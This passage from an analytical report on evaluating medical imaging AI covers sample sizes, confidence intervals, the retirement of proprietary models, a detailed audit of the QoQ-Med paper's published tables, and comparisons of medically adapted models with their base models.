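Few papers include these calculations. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining structures in images) from MICCAI 2023, a medical imaging conference. More than half (54.8%) reported no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals, yet 83.3% claimed to outperform earlier methods. The reviewers could estimate the missing intervals for 77 papers. The median width was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the median gap between the best and second-best methods was 0.01. In 64.9% of these papers, the second-best method's score lay inside the best method's interval. The best method's lead could still be real in those cases, because these intervals ignore the extra precision gained by testing both methods on the same images.

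*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), a second survey, takes this advantage into account. It examined 347 papers from the same conference and estimated the probability that the runner-up was really at least as good as the winner.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 126 | 221 |
| Used a significance test | 13% | 10% |
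| Papers with enough data for the estimate | 43 | 131 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |

The 86% is the share of papers whose results left more than a 5% chance that the claim was false, not the share of claims that are false. The papers didn't report how often the two methods were right on the same images, so the team assumed typical values from other data. The result held when the team varied this assumption.

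The share is so high because the tests are typically small and the gaps between methods narrow. The median classification test had 500 images, and the median gap in accuracy was one point, or five images. If two methods disagree on 51 images, and one is right on 28 of them and the other on the remaining 23, McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.48. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that showing a one-point gain takes at least eight times as many images, or about 4,000.

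These surveys cover specialized imaging models from 2023, but the habit is also common with language models. Miller notes that developers usually print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead is significant. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models gives confidence intervals, but Miller considers those for reading tests too narrow because they ignore that several questions can share a passage. In an informal search of psychology papers that used language models, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty for scores such as precision and recall.

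### How many melanomas a test needs

An evaluator can calculate the necessary size of a test before collecting any cases. In the formula that Miller gives, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level if the number of cases is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²,

where *V* is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a case. Miller's own example arrives at 969 questions for a 3-point difference, but it contains a slip. Its assumptions make *V* 1/12 rather than 1/9, so the answer should be 727. The example also assumes scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. When each answer is simply right or wrong, *V* is *d* − δ², where *d* is the share of cases on which exactly one model is right. With the 13% disagreement in the McNemar example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,130 cases.

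Recall is calculated only from the melanomas. Suppose one model finds 70% of them and another finds 75%, so δ is 0.05. The last column assumes that 3% of the lesions are melanomas, as in the skin example.

| Melanomas that only one model finds | Melanomas needed | Lesions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 306 | 10,200 |
| 20% | 620 | 20,700 |
| 30% | 934 | 31,100 |
| 40% (independent mistakes) | 1,248 | 41,600 |

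A small pilot test can show roughly how often the models disagree. If the result is unclear, it is reasonable to plan for 620 cases, each from a different patient. Measuring one model's recall takes fewer cases. According to Anglin's tables, about 320 positive cases are enough to estimate a recall of 70% to within 5 points.

The skin test has 30 melanomas. If two models disagreed on six of them, the same model would have to be right on all six, a 20-point difference in recall, for the mid-*p* value to fall below 0.05. To detect a 5-point difference, an evaluator can collect 620 melanomas from several hospitals instead of photographing 20,700 lesions, because recall doesn't depend on how many moles are in the test. The evaluator can then add a separate sample of moles to measure false alarms, and calculate precision for the mix of patients in the clinic.

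## Keeping a comparison valid as proprietary models change

Collecting 620 melanomas from several hospitals could take a year, and in that time the maker of a proprietary model may replace, alter or withdraw it. Test questions can also end up in the training data of later models. Each of these changes affects published comparisons differently.

### What happens to a published claim

Suppose a paper reports that an open model answered 74% of a benchmark's questions correctly and a proprietary model answered 70%.

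If the maker then releases a better model, both figures are still correct, but they no longer show that open models outperform proprietary ones. This can happen within months. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has the best score in all eight columns of MMBU's main table. In the October version of the paper, D'Cunha and colleagues separately compare eight models on every task, and Opus 5 ranks sixth.

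If the maker changes the service but keeps the name, the 70% may no longer describe what a buyer gets. *Current Landscape and Future Directions Regarding Generative Large Language Models*, a review of research on stroke care, found studies in which researchers treated a proprietary model as a static version because they had reached it through an API (an interface for programs), even though the provider can update such a model without telling anyone. Reviews that pool many studies have a similar problem. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors’ Reply*, agree with a critic of their mental health review that "GPT-4" can mean different versions in different studies.

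If the maker withdraws the model, the 70% score may well still be right, but nobody can rerun the test to look for a scoring error or try the model on another hospital's images.

Rerunning an old public test with newer models can inflate their scores, because the models may have trained on its questions. If a new proprietary model scores 80% where the earlier one scored 70%, part of the ten-point gain may come from that training. The original result isn't affected, but an evaluator who updates it may replace an outdated baseline with a contaminated one. Newer open models carry the same risk.

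### What became of GPT-4o and o4-mini

Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o and o4-mini as proprietary baselines for QoQ-Med in May 2025. The table lists the main later OpenAI models that appear in the company's retirement notices or in MMBU. Exact dates come from the models' snapshot names, many of which a user collected in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
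| 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024 | Three snapshots of GPT-4o |
| 16 April 2025 | o4-mini |
| May 2025 | Comparison with QoQ-Med |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 |
| 17 February 2026 | OpenAI removes "chatgpt-4o-latest" from its API |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 |
| By mid-July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| By 1 October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol |
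| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown of o4-mini and the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of the other two GPT-4o snapshots |

As of December 2026, o4-mini is no longer available through OpenAI's standard API, but two of the three dated versions of GPT-4o still are. If a paper identifies its model only as "GPT-4o", that could mean any of the three or "chatgpt-4o-latest", so readers may not know whether the tested version is still available.

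On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave six months' notice for o4-mini, on 22 April, but only three months' notice for the last GPT-4o snapshots, on 14 October. The page gives no reason for the shorter notice. Preview models can be retired with two weeks' notice. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown, but few researchers are likely to do so to check somebody else's result.

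Even the recommended replacement for a model can change. According to a post in the forum thread *Clarification needed*, OpenAI first told GPT-5 users to move to GPT-5.5. By August 2026 it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November GPT-6.1 Sol. A study plan that names one proprietary model a year in advance will probably test an old one. It is safer to set a rule, such as "the maker's most capable generally available model on the day we finish collecting cases", and then run all the models within a few days.

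Retiring a proprietary model also affects hospitals that have fine-tuned it, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the base model. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform, which will make it even harder to train an open and a proprietary model on the same data.

### Findings that expire and findings that last

Gu and colleagues tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5 in their 2025 preprint. By the time *Nature Medicine* published what appears to be a later version in June 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5. The preprint's models were out of date by then, which matters more for some of its conclusions than for others.

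GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the *JAMA* questions correctly without seeing an image. That result remains valid as models change, because it shows that most of the questions can be answered from the text alone. The conclusion that leading models are brittle, however, must be retested with each generation. Gu and colleagues found that performance under their stricter conditions improved from one generation to the next, though they call the gains modest.

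Evaluators should also rerun the text-only test with every new model, because newer models may be better at guessing. Suppose a benchmark's text-only floor was 47% when its builders measured it, and a new model scores 60% with images. If that model can score 55% without images, the images add only 5 points, rather than the 13 points calculated from the old floor.

It will soon be impossible to repeat the preprint's tests of OpenAI models through the standard API. o4-mini is already unavailable there, GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o is due to follow the next January. Anyone can still download the open-weight DeepSeek-VL2, but its scores were too low to be much help in judging the stronger models.

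Some questions about the preprint will be harder to settle once GPT-5 is no longer available. For example, researchers would need its saved replies to tell whether it got the swapped images wrong because it stuck to the old answers or because it misread the new images.

### MMBU's newer scores

The table shows the latest MMBU scores that D'Cunha and colleagues report for proprietary models and one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B. The eight-task average covers about 25,000 questions. The public and private scores come from the hard set.

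| Model | Eight-task average | Public questions | Private questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.453 | 0.370 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.425 | 0.348 | 0.304 | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.404 | 0.318 | 0.274 | 0.044 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.396 | 0.288 | 0.248 | 0.040 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.365 | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.361 | 0.279 | 0.270 | 0.009 |
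| GPT-6 Luna | 0.343 | 0.254 | 0.218 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.174 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not reported | 0.338 | 0.298 | 0.040 |

All nine models did worse on the private questions, but the public and private questions come from different sources, so the last column can't measure contamination. Comparing an older model with its successor is somewhat more informative, because both were tested on the same two sets of questions. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the score rose by 9.1 points on the public questions and 6.6 on the private ones. We would expect a pattern like this if Opus 5.5 had been trained on the public questions. But a rough 95% interval for the 2.5-point difference runs from about 0 to 5 points, and Opus 5.5 may have improved most on the kinds of image that are more common in the public part. From GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, the score rose by 5.0 points on both parts,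 so this comparison shows no sign of training on the public questions.

The new results are of little use for comparing open medical models with current proprietary ones. Qwen3.8-27B trails Opus 5.5 by 18 points on the eight-task average, but it is a general model. MedGemma, Lingshu and the other medically adapted models appear only in MMBU's main table, which uses different prompts and scoring. Opus 5 is the only model in both comparisons. Anyone with suitable hardware could run the medical models with the new prompts and scoring, because their weights are still available.

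Withdrawing a proprietary model can also affect scoring. If Anthropic withdraws Claude Sonnet 5, the judge used for the eight-task averages, the maintainers will need another judge for new models and will have to rescore the older models' replies with it to keep the table consistent. The main table avoids this problem because its judge is open-weight.

### Remedies and what they cost

An evaluator should call a dated snapshot instead of an alias (a general name such as "gpt-4o" that the maker can switch to a different version). A snapshot only works until the maker shuts it down, and some models may not have a dated name. The user's list in *Deprecation notice* has one for GPT-5.5 but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Versions are even harder to identify on chat websites. *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability* tested five of these sites in June 2026 and found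 no permanent version number, build date or snapshot on any of them.

When no snapshot is available, the evaluator can check whether the service has changed by asking the same 500 questions at the start and end of the study. Some answers will change even if the service hasn't. GPT-5 mini changed 7.5% of its answers when PSF-Med's test was repeated, which would be about 38 of 500. If 75 answers change during the study, the model or its settings have probably changed too, even if accuracy stays the same. The evaluator can measure a particular model's normal rate by asking the questions twice in the first week.

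Saving a proprietary model's replies is the best protection against its withdrawal. Other researchers can then correct a wrong label, fix the parser, calculate macro-F1 or try another judge long after the model has gone, though they can't test new prompts or images. The replies need little storage. At 2,000 characters each, replies to all 12,465 questions in MMBU's hard set would take up about 25 megabytes per model. Privacy is a bigger problem, since replies may repeat details about patients or reveal private test questions. In such cases the evaluator can publish the replies to public questions and keep the others under controlled access.

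In October 2026, somebody asked on OpenAI's developer forum for archived replies and benchmark data from a version of GPT-3.5 that had shut down two years earlier. A month later, the thread still had no answer. Evaluators should keep their own copies of replies and benchmark data instead of relying on the maker's tools. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its evaluation platform and stored prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026.

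Released code makes it easy to run the same test on a new model. Inspect Evals' *VQA-RAD*, an open implementation of that benchmark, runs with a single command. The example in its instructions uses GPT-5 nano, which is due to shut down on 11 December, so users will have to substitute another model after that. The code also needs maintenance as interfaces change.

An evaluator can check whether an update to the test code has affected the scores by rerunning a fixed open-weight model. Suppose the model scores 60% in May and 64% in December. Its weights are the same, so the increase must come from the test procedure or random variation. If a proprietary service rises from 70% to 75% over the same period, the evaluator shouldn't attribute all five points to improvements in the model. The evaluator needs a saved copy of the open model's weights and the software that runs them, because a company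 that hosts an open-weight model can change its set-up too. The open model should also score well above the floor, or its score will hardly change when the procedure does.

Living leaderboards, to which maintainers keep adding new models, are the most direct way to deal with outdated baselines. MMBU has one, and *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) presents an evaluation framework designed to be extended. Someone has to pay for the runs and check each entry. If the maintainers improve the prompts or scoring, they can't rerun proprietary models that have since disappeared, so they must drop those models' scores or show them separately. They also need to replace some private questions occasionally, since every test of a proprietary model exposes them.

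### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM are checklists for reporting medical studies of language models. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* used them to draw up a list of essential details, then looked for these in 246 radiology studies. Every study named its models, but many left out what a reader would need to identify or repeat the run:

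| Detail | Studies that gave it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | 68 (27.6%) |
| Date of access | 88 (35.8%) |
| Full prompts | 101 (41.1%) |

Another 64 studies (26.0%) gave no prompts at all. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, which applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine, also found that many omitted model and prompt details and few reported sharing code.

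A version number and a date identify a model but don't keep its behaviour from changing. For proprietary models, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* therefore recommends reporting the maker's version string, the exact range of dates, and any changes to the service that the maker announced during the study, along with saved transcripts where possible. If the maker doesn't guarantee a stable version, researchers should list this as a limitation. The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* also includes an item on whether the test patients were kept separate from those used to develop the prompts, which matters whenever an evaluator adjusts an old prompt for a new model.

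Giving the model and date in the methods section takes only a few words. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, for example, lists "GPT-4o (6 August 2024)" and "o4-mini (16 April 2025)". The same details belong in the abstract, where authors are more likely to write that their model "outperforms proprietary models". A claim that the model "scored 4 points higher than o4-mini (16 April 2025) in May 2025" is less impressive, but it will still be true when o4-mini is no longer available.

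A hospital choosing a system today still needs to test the models currently on sale. This needn't be expensive if it already has labelled cases. In NeuroVLM-Bench, GPT-4o cost about three cents per scan with 20 worked examples, so 1,000 scans at that price would cost about $30.

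## Checking a published comparison against its own tables: QoQ-Med and o4-mini

o4-mini has gone from OpenAI's standard API, so outsiders can no longer repeat its 2025 comparison with QoQ-Med there. They can still check the published numbers, because Dai and colleagues did something few teams do. Besides the model's weights and training code, they published accuracy, recall, precision and F1 on each of 26 image datasets for seven trained models. Most of the problems below are visible only because of those tables. A paper that gives only averages could have the same problems without anyone noticing.

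All the numbers below come from the preprint dated 31 May 2025. Dai and colleagues presented the work that December in a talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

QoQ-Med comes in a 7B and a 32B version, both trained on CLIMB with a reinforcement-learning method called DRPO. Like the existing method GRPO, DRPO has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score better than the rest. It also gives more weight to questions from small or difficult domains (kinds of image, such as mammograms) and from small or difficult groups within a domain.

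### The winner depends on the score

According to the main text, QoQ-Med beats GPT-4o, and it beats o4-mini in every domain except MRI. The caption of the accompanying chart has it ahead of all open and closed models in all eight domains. Both statements are about accuracy. On macro-F1, the proprietary models have the higher averages:

| Model | Chest X-ray | Mammography | CT | Ultrasound | Average of all eight domains |
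|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.189 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.205 | 0.394 |
| GPT-4o | 0.244 | 0.056 | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.364 |
| QoQ-Med-32B | 0.203 | 0.224 | 0.257 | 0.260 | 0.316 |
| QoQ-Med-7B | 0.125 | 0.253 | 0.321 | 0.240 | 0.286 |

Most of o4-mini's lead comes from the four domains not shown separately: skin, retina, MRI and tissue slides. If the published averages are right, o4-mini averages about 0.52 across those four, compared with 0.40 for QoQ-Med-32B.

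Dai and colleagues acknowledge this in the caption of the full results, where they write that QoQ-Med-7B rivals the closed models in accuracy but has a lower F1. In the abstract, they say that QoQ-Med reaches o4-mini's performance at highlighting the relevant part of an image. They don't claim that it beats o4-mini at diagnosis, though a hurried reader could easily take the sentence to be about diagnosis.

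The highlighting score is the overlap (IoU) between the model's box and an outline of the relevant area. Where a dataset had no outlines, the team generated them with another AI model, BiomedParse, so part of the score measures agreement with BiomedParse. QoQ-Med was also trained on this task, with a fifth of its training reward depending on overlap with such outlines. Because the score compares a rectangle with an irregular shape, even a perfect box around a round lesion gets only 0.79.

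### Two kinds of accuracy in one table

Dai and colleagues call their accuracy score "balanced accuracy", but the formula in their appendix is label-wise accuracy, which also gives a model credit for each diagnosis it correctly leaves out. Balanced accuracy usually means average recall, which the per-dataset tables also include. QoQ-Med-32B's average recall is 0.402, while its published "accuracy" is 0.707.

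The formula is generous. On COVID-BLUES, a lung ultrasound test, all seven models have a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, yet each gets an accuracy of 0.5. A model would get these scores if it never gave a valid answer, or if the scoring program never recognized one.

The formula also sets a minimum accuracy. If each image has one correct label out of K, a model that gets every image wrong still scores 1 − 2/K. Two of the three retinal datasets have five grades. The paper lists three for the third, although its results fit four. A model that misread every retinal photograph would average at least (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.33) / 3, or 0.51. The published accuracies, 0.378 for o4-mini and 0.401 for GPT-4o, are both below that minimum.

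These two scores are impossible under the stated formula if the models gave valid answers. Blank answers wouldn't explain them either, because a model that never answered would score at least 0.75. On tissue slides, o4-mini scored 0.514, below the minimum of 0.55.

The chest X-ray figures are less clear-cut, since an X-ray can have several findings and a model can be wrong about all of them. But two of the five chest datasets have a single diagnosis per image, with minimum scores of 0.33 and 0.50. To average 0.198 over all five, o4-mini would have to get about 95% of the yes-or-no decisions wrong on the other three, reporting nearly every finding that was absent and missing nearly every one that was present.

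The most likely explanation is that the proprietary models' accuracies are on a different scale from QoQ-Med's. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't mention a second scale for these results, but another part of the appendix describes an exact-match rule that would make the proprietary models' scores unremarkable. Unreadable replies may also have lowered the scores if the scoring program gave them zero outright. Something like this probably happened to at least one model, because LLaVA-Med has an accuracy of 0.000 on tissue slides, which is also impossible under the formula.

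If the proprietary models' figures are plain accuracy, a fair comparison needs QoQ-Med's plain accuracy as well. It can be worked out from the per-dataset tables for retinal photographs, where both proprietary scores fall below the minimum, and for tissue slides, where only o4-mini's does:

| Images | Lowest possible label-wise accuracy | QoQ-Med-32B, published | QoQ-Med-32B, plain accuracy | o4-mini, published | GPT-4o, published |
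|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.51 | 0.691 | 0.29 | 0.378 | 0.401 |
| Tissue slides | 0.55 | 0.726 | 0.39 | 0.514 | 0.575 |

On this reading, QoQ-Med-32B's large leads in both domains become clear losses. The final 7B model has no per-dataset table, but its published accuracy on retinal photographs is 0.670. Choosing one answer for each dataset and giving it for every photograph scores 0.669.

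If a different program scored the proprietary models, it may also have calculated their macro-F1 differently, so o4-mini's lead on that score isn't certain. The raw replies from all the models would resolve this doubt.

### What the 43% compares

The paper's best-known result is a 43% improvement in macro-F1 for 7B models, from 0.200 with GRPO to 0.286 with DRPO. But the same table lists PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, at 0.234, which makes DRPO's improvement over PPO 22%.

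The abstract limits the claim to "critic-free" methods. This excludes PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how good an answer will be. Critics use a lot of memory and computing time, so it is reasonable to compare critic-free methods with each other. In the main text, however, Dai and colleagues describe the 43% as an improvement over "the best baseline method", which is wrong. They make the same comparison for accuracy, but their gain of 6.1 percentage points is over ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the gain over PPO is only 2.1 points.

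DRPO's eight domain scores average 0.298, not the 0.286 given in the table. The table's averages for GRPO and PPO are correct. If the domain scores are right, DRPO's improvement is 49% over GRPO and 27% over PPO. DRPO has a higher F1 than the competing methods in six of the eight domains, not seven as Dai and colleagues write. GRPO and PPO are both better on tissue slides, and a method called RLOO is better on retinal photographs.

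The size of the improvement also depends on which score is used. The table compares four of the models for which Dai and colleagues report average recall. "Domain-only DRPO" gives extra weight to small or difficult domains, but not to groups of questions within them.

| Model | Published "accuracy" | Average recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 0.613 | 0.330 | 0.200 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.665 | 0.343 | 0.234 |
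| 7B, domain-only DRPO | 0.679 | 0.359 | 0.260 |
| 32B, full DRPO | 0.707 | 0.402 | 0.316 |

Macro-F1 rises by 29% from GRPO to domain-only DRPO, but average recall rises by only 9%. Much of that difference comes from models that give the same answer to every image.

### Two opposite constant answers

The clearest case is CMMD, a set of mammograms labelled benign or malignant:

| Model | Accuracy | Average recall | Average precision | Macro-F1 |
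|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 0.111 | 0.500 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| 7B, domain-only DRPO | 0.889 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.471 |

Accuracy rises from 11% to 89% with DRPO, but average recall is 0.5 in both rows. On a two-class test, a model that always gives the same answer also has an average recall of 0.5, because it identifies all of one class and none of the other. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that DRPO made the model better at telling the classes apart.

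The other figures fit too. If the test has 24 images of one class and 3 of the other, a model that always gives the rarer answer is right on 3 of 27, or 0.111. Its F1 is 6/30 for the rarer class and zero for the other, which average 0.100. A model that always gives the more common answer is right on 24 of 27, or 0.889. Its F1 scores are 48/51 and zero, which average 0.471. So neither model shows any ability to tell a benign mammogram from a malignant one, and the second scores higher only because its answer is more common in the test.

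The mammography score is the average of three datasets, so this switch alone adds (0.471 − 0.100) / 3, or 0.124, to mammography macro-F1. That is 81% of the 0.153 mammography gain from GRPO to domain-only DRPO. For accuracy, CMMD accounts for 93% of the mammography gain. It also accounts for about half of the overall accuracy gain across all 26 datasets, because the eight domains are weighted equally and mammography has only three datasets.

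Dai and colleagues name mammography as one of the understudied domains where DRPO helps most. QoQ-Med-32B's results on CMMD are identical to those of the domain-only model, so it too apparently gives the more common answer every time. There is no per-dataset table for the final 7B model, so readers can't tell how much of its mammography gain comes from doing the same.

The GRPO model's results are consistent with giving the same answer every time on 14 of the 26 datasets, compared with 11 for domain-only DRPO and 7 for QoQ-Med-32B. The drop from 14 to 11 favours DRPO, since the two models are the same size. But the seven datasets for QoQ-Med-32B include all five CT datasets, so its CT score of 0.257 is what a program would get without looking at the scans. They also include ISIC-2020, where the model has to say whether a skin lesion is malignant.

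On the test for bleeding in the brain, all seven models' results are consistent with giving the same answer every time. In one of the paper's examples, QoQ-Med correctly answers "No Hemorrhage" for a head CT slice after several paragraphs of reasoning, which Dai and colleagues present as a good use of clinical knowledge. A model that gave this answer to every slice would also have been right. The reasoning also includes the false claim that fresh blood usually looks darker than the brain on a CT scan without contrast, when it usually looks brighter.

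If a model gives the same answer to every question in a dataset, its average recall is exactly one divided by the number of classes (0.50 for two, 0.33 for three, 0.20 for five). Readers can therefore find constant answers in any paper that gives recall for each dataset. A useless model that varies its answers can also have one of these values by chance, so precision and F1 are worth checking too. In the cases counted here, recall, precision and F1 all match a constant answer.

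### Tests with at most 24 images per class

The CMMD result is a reason to check how large the tests were. In Brain Tumor 2, a set of MRI scans with or without a tumour, the seven models' accuracies are 0.415, 0.610, 0.659, 0.878 and 0.976, with two values occurring twice. All are multiples of 1/41, so the test apparently had 41 images.

On Brain Tumor 2, QoQ-Med-32B got 40 of 41 right, an accuracy of 97.6% with a 95% Wilson interval from 87% to 99.6%. The PPO and domain-only DRPO models each got 36 right, for an interval from 74% to 95%. Brain Tumor 2 makes up half of the MRI score, and therefore a sixteenth of the overall average.

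The other tests with one label per image look just as small, since their recalls are consistent with at most 24 images per class. For example, the results on CLIMB's four-class "Brain Tumor" dataset are consistent with 96 images, although its test split has 394. Dai and colleagues write that they used CLIMB's original split, so they presumably evaluated the models on a sample of it. If a model recognizes 12 of 24 images in a class, its recall is 50%, with an interval from 31% to 69%, and one more correct image raises the recall by 4 points.

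Sampling equal numbers from each class keeps a model from scoring well just by naming the most common diagnosis. CMMD lacked this protection because one of its classes had only three images.

The averages over all 26 datasets are more reliable than the scores on individual datasets. If each dataset has about 100 test images, the standard error of such an average is only about 0.01. The choice of images is therefore unlikely to explain o4-mini's 0.078 lead over QoQ-Med-32B in average macro-F1, though it could easily explain a difference of that size on a single dataset. Dai and colleagues report no confidence intervals and apparently trained each model once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs.

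### Trained on the same datasets

QoQ-Med should have had a considerable advantage because it was trained on these datasets' training splits, while o4-mini and GPT-4o were apparently given no examples. If the macro-F1 scores are comparable, QoQ-Med still scored lower overall than both proprietary models.

QoQ-Med's advantage may have been even greater on some images. The four-class "Brain Tumor" dataset is SARTAJ, the collection in which most test images have a near copy in the training set. MRI is by far QoQ-Med's best domain, with a macro-F1 of 0.810 for the 32B model, and SARTAJ accounts for half of that score. Even on MRI, Dai and colleagues report that o4-mini had the higher accuracy.

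The team also stopped each training run when accuracy no longer improved. The paper doesn't identify the images used for this decision. If they came from the split used for the final results, all the trained models' scores are probably a little too high. This would affect the comparison with o4-mini more than the one between DRPO and GRPO, since models trained with either method would benefit.

### The claims that survive

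DRPO's improvement over GRPO is the best-supported result. Both methods started from the same 7B model and used the same data and, unless the paper notes otherwise, the same settings. Even without mammography, average macro-F1 over the other seven domains rises from 0.221 with GRPO to 0.304 with DRPO, or 38%. The corresponding improvement over PPO is 28%. Dai and colleagues also trained DRPO and GRPO on equal shares of every dataset, and DRPO still did better, so its advantage doesn't come only from correcting for dataset size.

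DRPO also scored higher than GRPO in a separate experiment. The models used chest X-rays, heart traces and health records from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital data, to predict how long patients would stay and whether they would die or go into hospice care within 48 hours. F1 rose from 0.105 with GRPO to 0.283 with DRPO for length of stay, and from 0.354 to 0.597 for the 48-hour outcome. The experiment didn't include PPO or any proprietary model.

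The evidence that QoQ-Med-32B beats proprietary models is much weaker. On macro-F1, it beats GPT-4o on mammography, CT and ultrasound, and o4-mini on chest X-rays and ultrasound. But its CT score equals what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. It also gives the same answer throughout CMMD, which contributes 0.157 to its mammography score, nearly three times GPT-4o's whole score of 0.056. The remaining leads are 0.029 over GPT-4o and 0.055 over o4-mini on ultrasound, and 0.014 over o4-mini on chest X-rays. All three are small for tests of this size.

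In work from January 2026, the team still uses the label-wise formula and calls it "balanced accuracy", and it has added a word-overlap score for open-ended questions. Readers will have to convert the newer accuracy figures before comparing them with anyone else's.

Anyone can still download QoQ-Med, run it on CLIMB's full test splits and save the replies. Two of the three dated versions of GPT-4o are available until 14 January 2027, although the paper doesn't specify which version the team used. Until then, a researcher could score both models with the same program and find out whether GPT-4o's 0.401 on retinal photographs was plain accuracy.

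## Judging what caused a win and whether it holds in clinical work

The comparison of DRPO with GRPO isolates the effect of the training method, because both started from the same model. But a medically adapted model and a proprietary one differ in size, design, general training data and usually age, so a win for the medical model doesn't show that its medical training was the cause. If the base model would have won anyway, a hospital that is thinking of training a model on its own scans can skip the training.

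### The base model as a control

Comparing an adapted model with its own base removes most of these differences, but not the effect of the prompt. Whether MedGemma beat Gemma depended on a single short instruction, so an evaluator should use validation data to find the best prompt for each model separately.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of this kind. It compares ten medical language models and two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, with their base models. The developers of six of the nine medical model families in the study had already made such a comparison, but none had tested whether the difference could be due to chance. Jeong and colleagues tried up to 11 prompt formats for each model and, when the prompt included three worked examples,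 ten sets of examples with each format. They counted a medical model as better only if the 95% bootstrap interval for its lead was entirely above zero.

The two vision-language pairs and eight image datasets gave 16 comparisons. Without worked examples, the medical models won one, tied 12 and lost three. With examples, they won one, tied 13 and lost two. When the team allowed only option letters as answers, the medical models without examples won one, tied 14 and lost one, so badly formatted answers don't explain the lack of a lead. Fine-tuning both models in each pair on a dataset's training questions didn't give the medical models a consistent lead either.

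Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison in a way that favoured the medical models. They chose the prompt that suited the medical model, used it for both models, and counted any lead as a win. The table shows the share of comparisons that the medical models won when the prompts had no worked examples.

| Questions | Best prompt for each model, significant leads only | Medical model's prompt for both, any lead |
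|---|---|---|
| About images | 6.3% | 62.5% |
| Medical knowledge, text only | 9.0% | 74.2% |
| Clinical notes, text only | 28.0% | 60.0% |

For images, the favourable method gives ten wins out of 16. Two equally good models would each win about eight, so even this result is weak evidence that medical training helps.

The 12 ties don't prove that the models were equal. Five of the eight image datasets were subjects from MMMU, a general exam benchmark, with only 25 test questions each. If two models disagreed on ten of the 25, one would have to get eight of those ten right to win, a lead of 24 points. The results on VQA-RAD, PathVQA and SLAKE are more informative, because these tests are larger and the models in each pair still scored about the same. But LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo date from 2023 and learned medicine from journal articles and textbooks, and developers have since trained models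 on large collections of hospital images.

### Where medical training helps

D'Cunha and colleagues tested newer models on MMBU and found that only about half of the adapted models beat their base. They counted a win when the adapted model answered a question correctly and its base didn't. MedGemma 4B won 18.7% of the multiple-choice classification questions and lost 13.4%, a net gain of about 5 points. OctoMed had a net gain of between 5 and 6 points, and Lingshu-32B just over 1. Models with more medical training data tended to win more often, but they also differed in size and training method. In the earlier comparison with VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, gains on these older benchmarks often didn't carry over to MMBU, possibly because of contamination.

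The benefit also depends on the task. The table compares MedGemma 4B with its base, Gemma 3 4B, using results from the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). The chest X-ray scores are macro-F1 and the others are accuracy, all in percent.

| Test | Data source new to MedGemma | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs (EyePACS) | No | 14.4 | 64.9 | 50.5 |
| Tissue samples | No | 37.1 | 69.8 | 32.7 |
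| Skin conditions | No | 52.5 | 71.8 | 19.3 |
| Chest X-rays (CXR14) | Yes | 32.0 | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Yes | 32.6 | 48.1 | 15.5 |
| MedXpertQA, questions with images | Yes | 22.3 | 24.4 | 2.1 |

The chest X-ray gains are the most persuasive, because Google didn't train MedGemma on either collection. The retinal gain is larger but harder to interpret. Gemma scored below the 20% expected from random guessing among five grades, and MedGemma had trained on about 199,000 photographs from EyePACS. Some of the 50-point gain probably comes from learning that collection's grading conventions.

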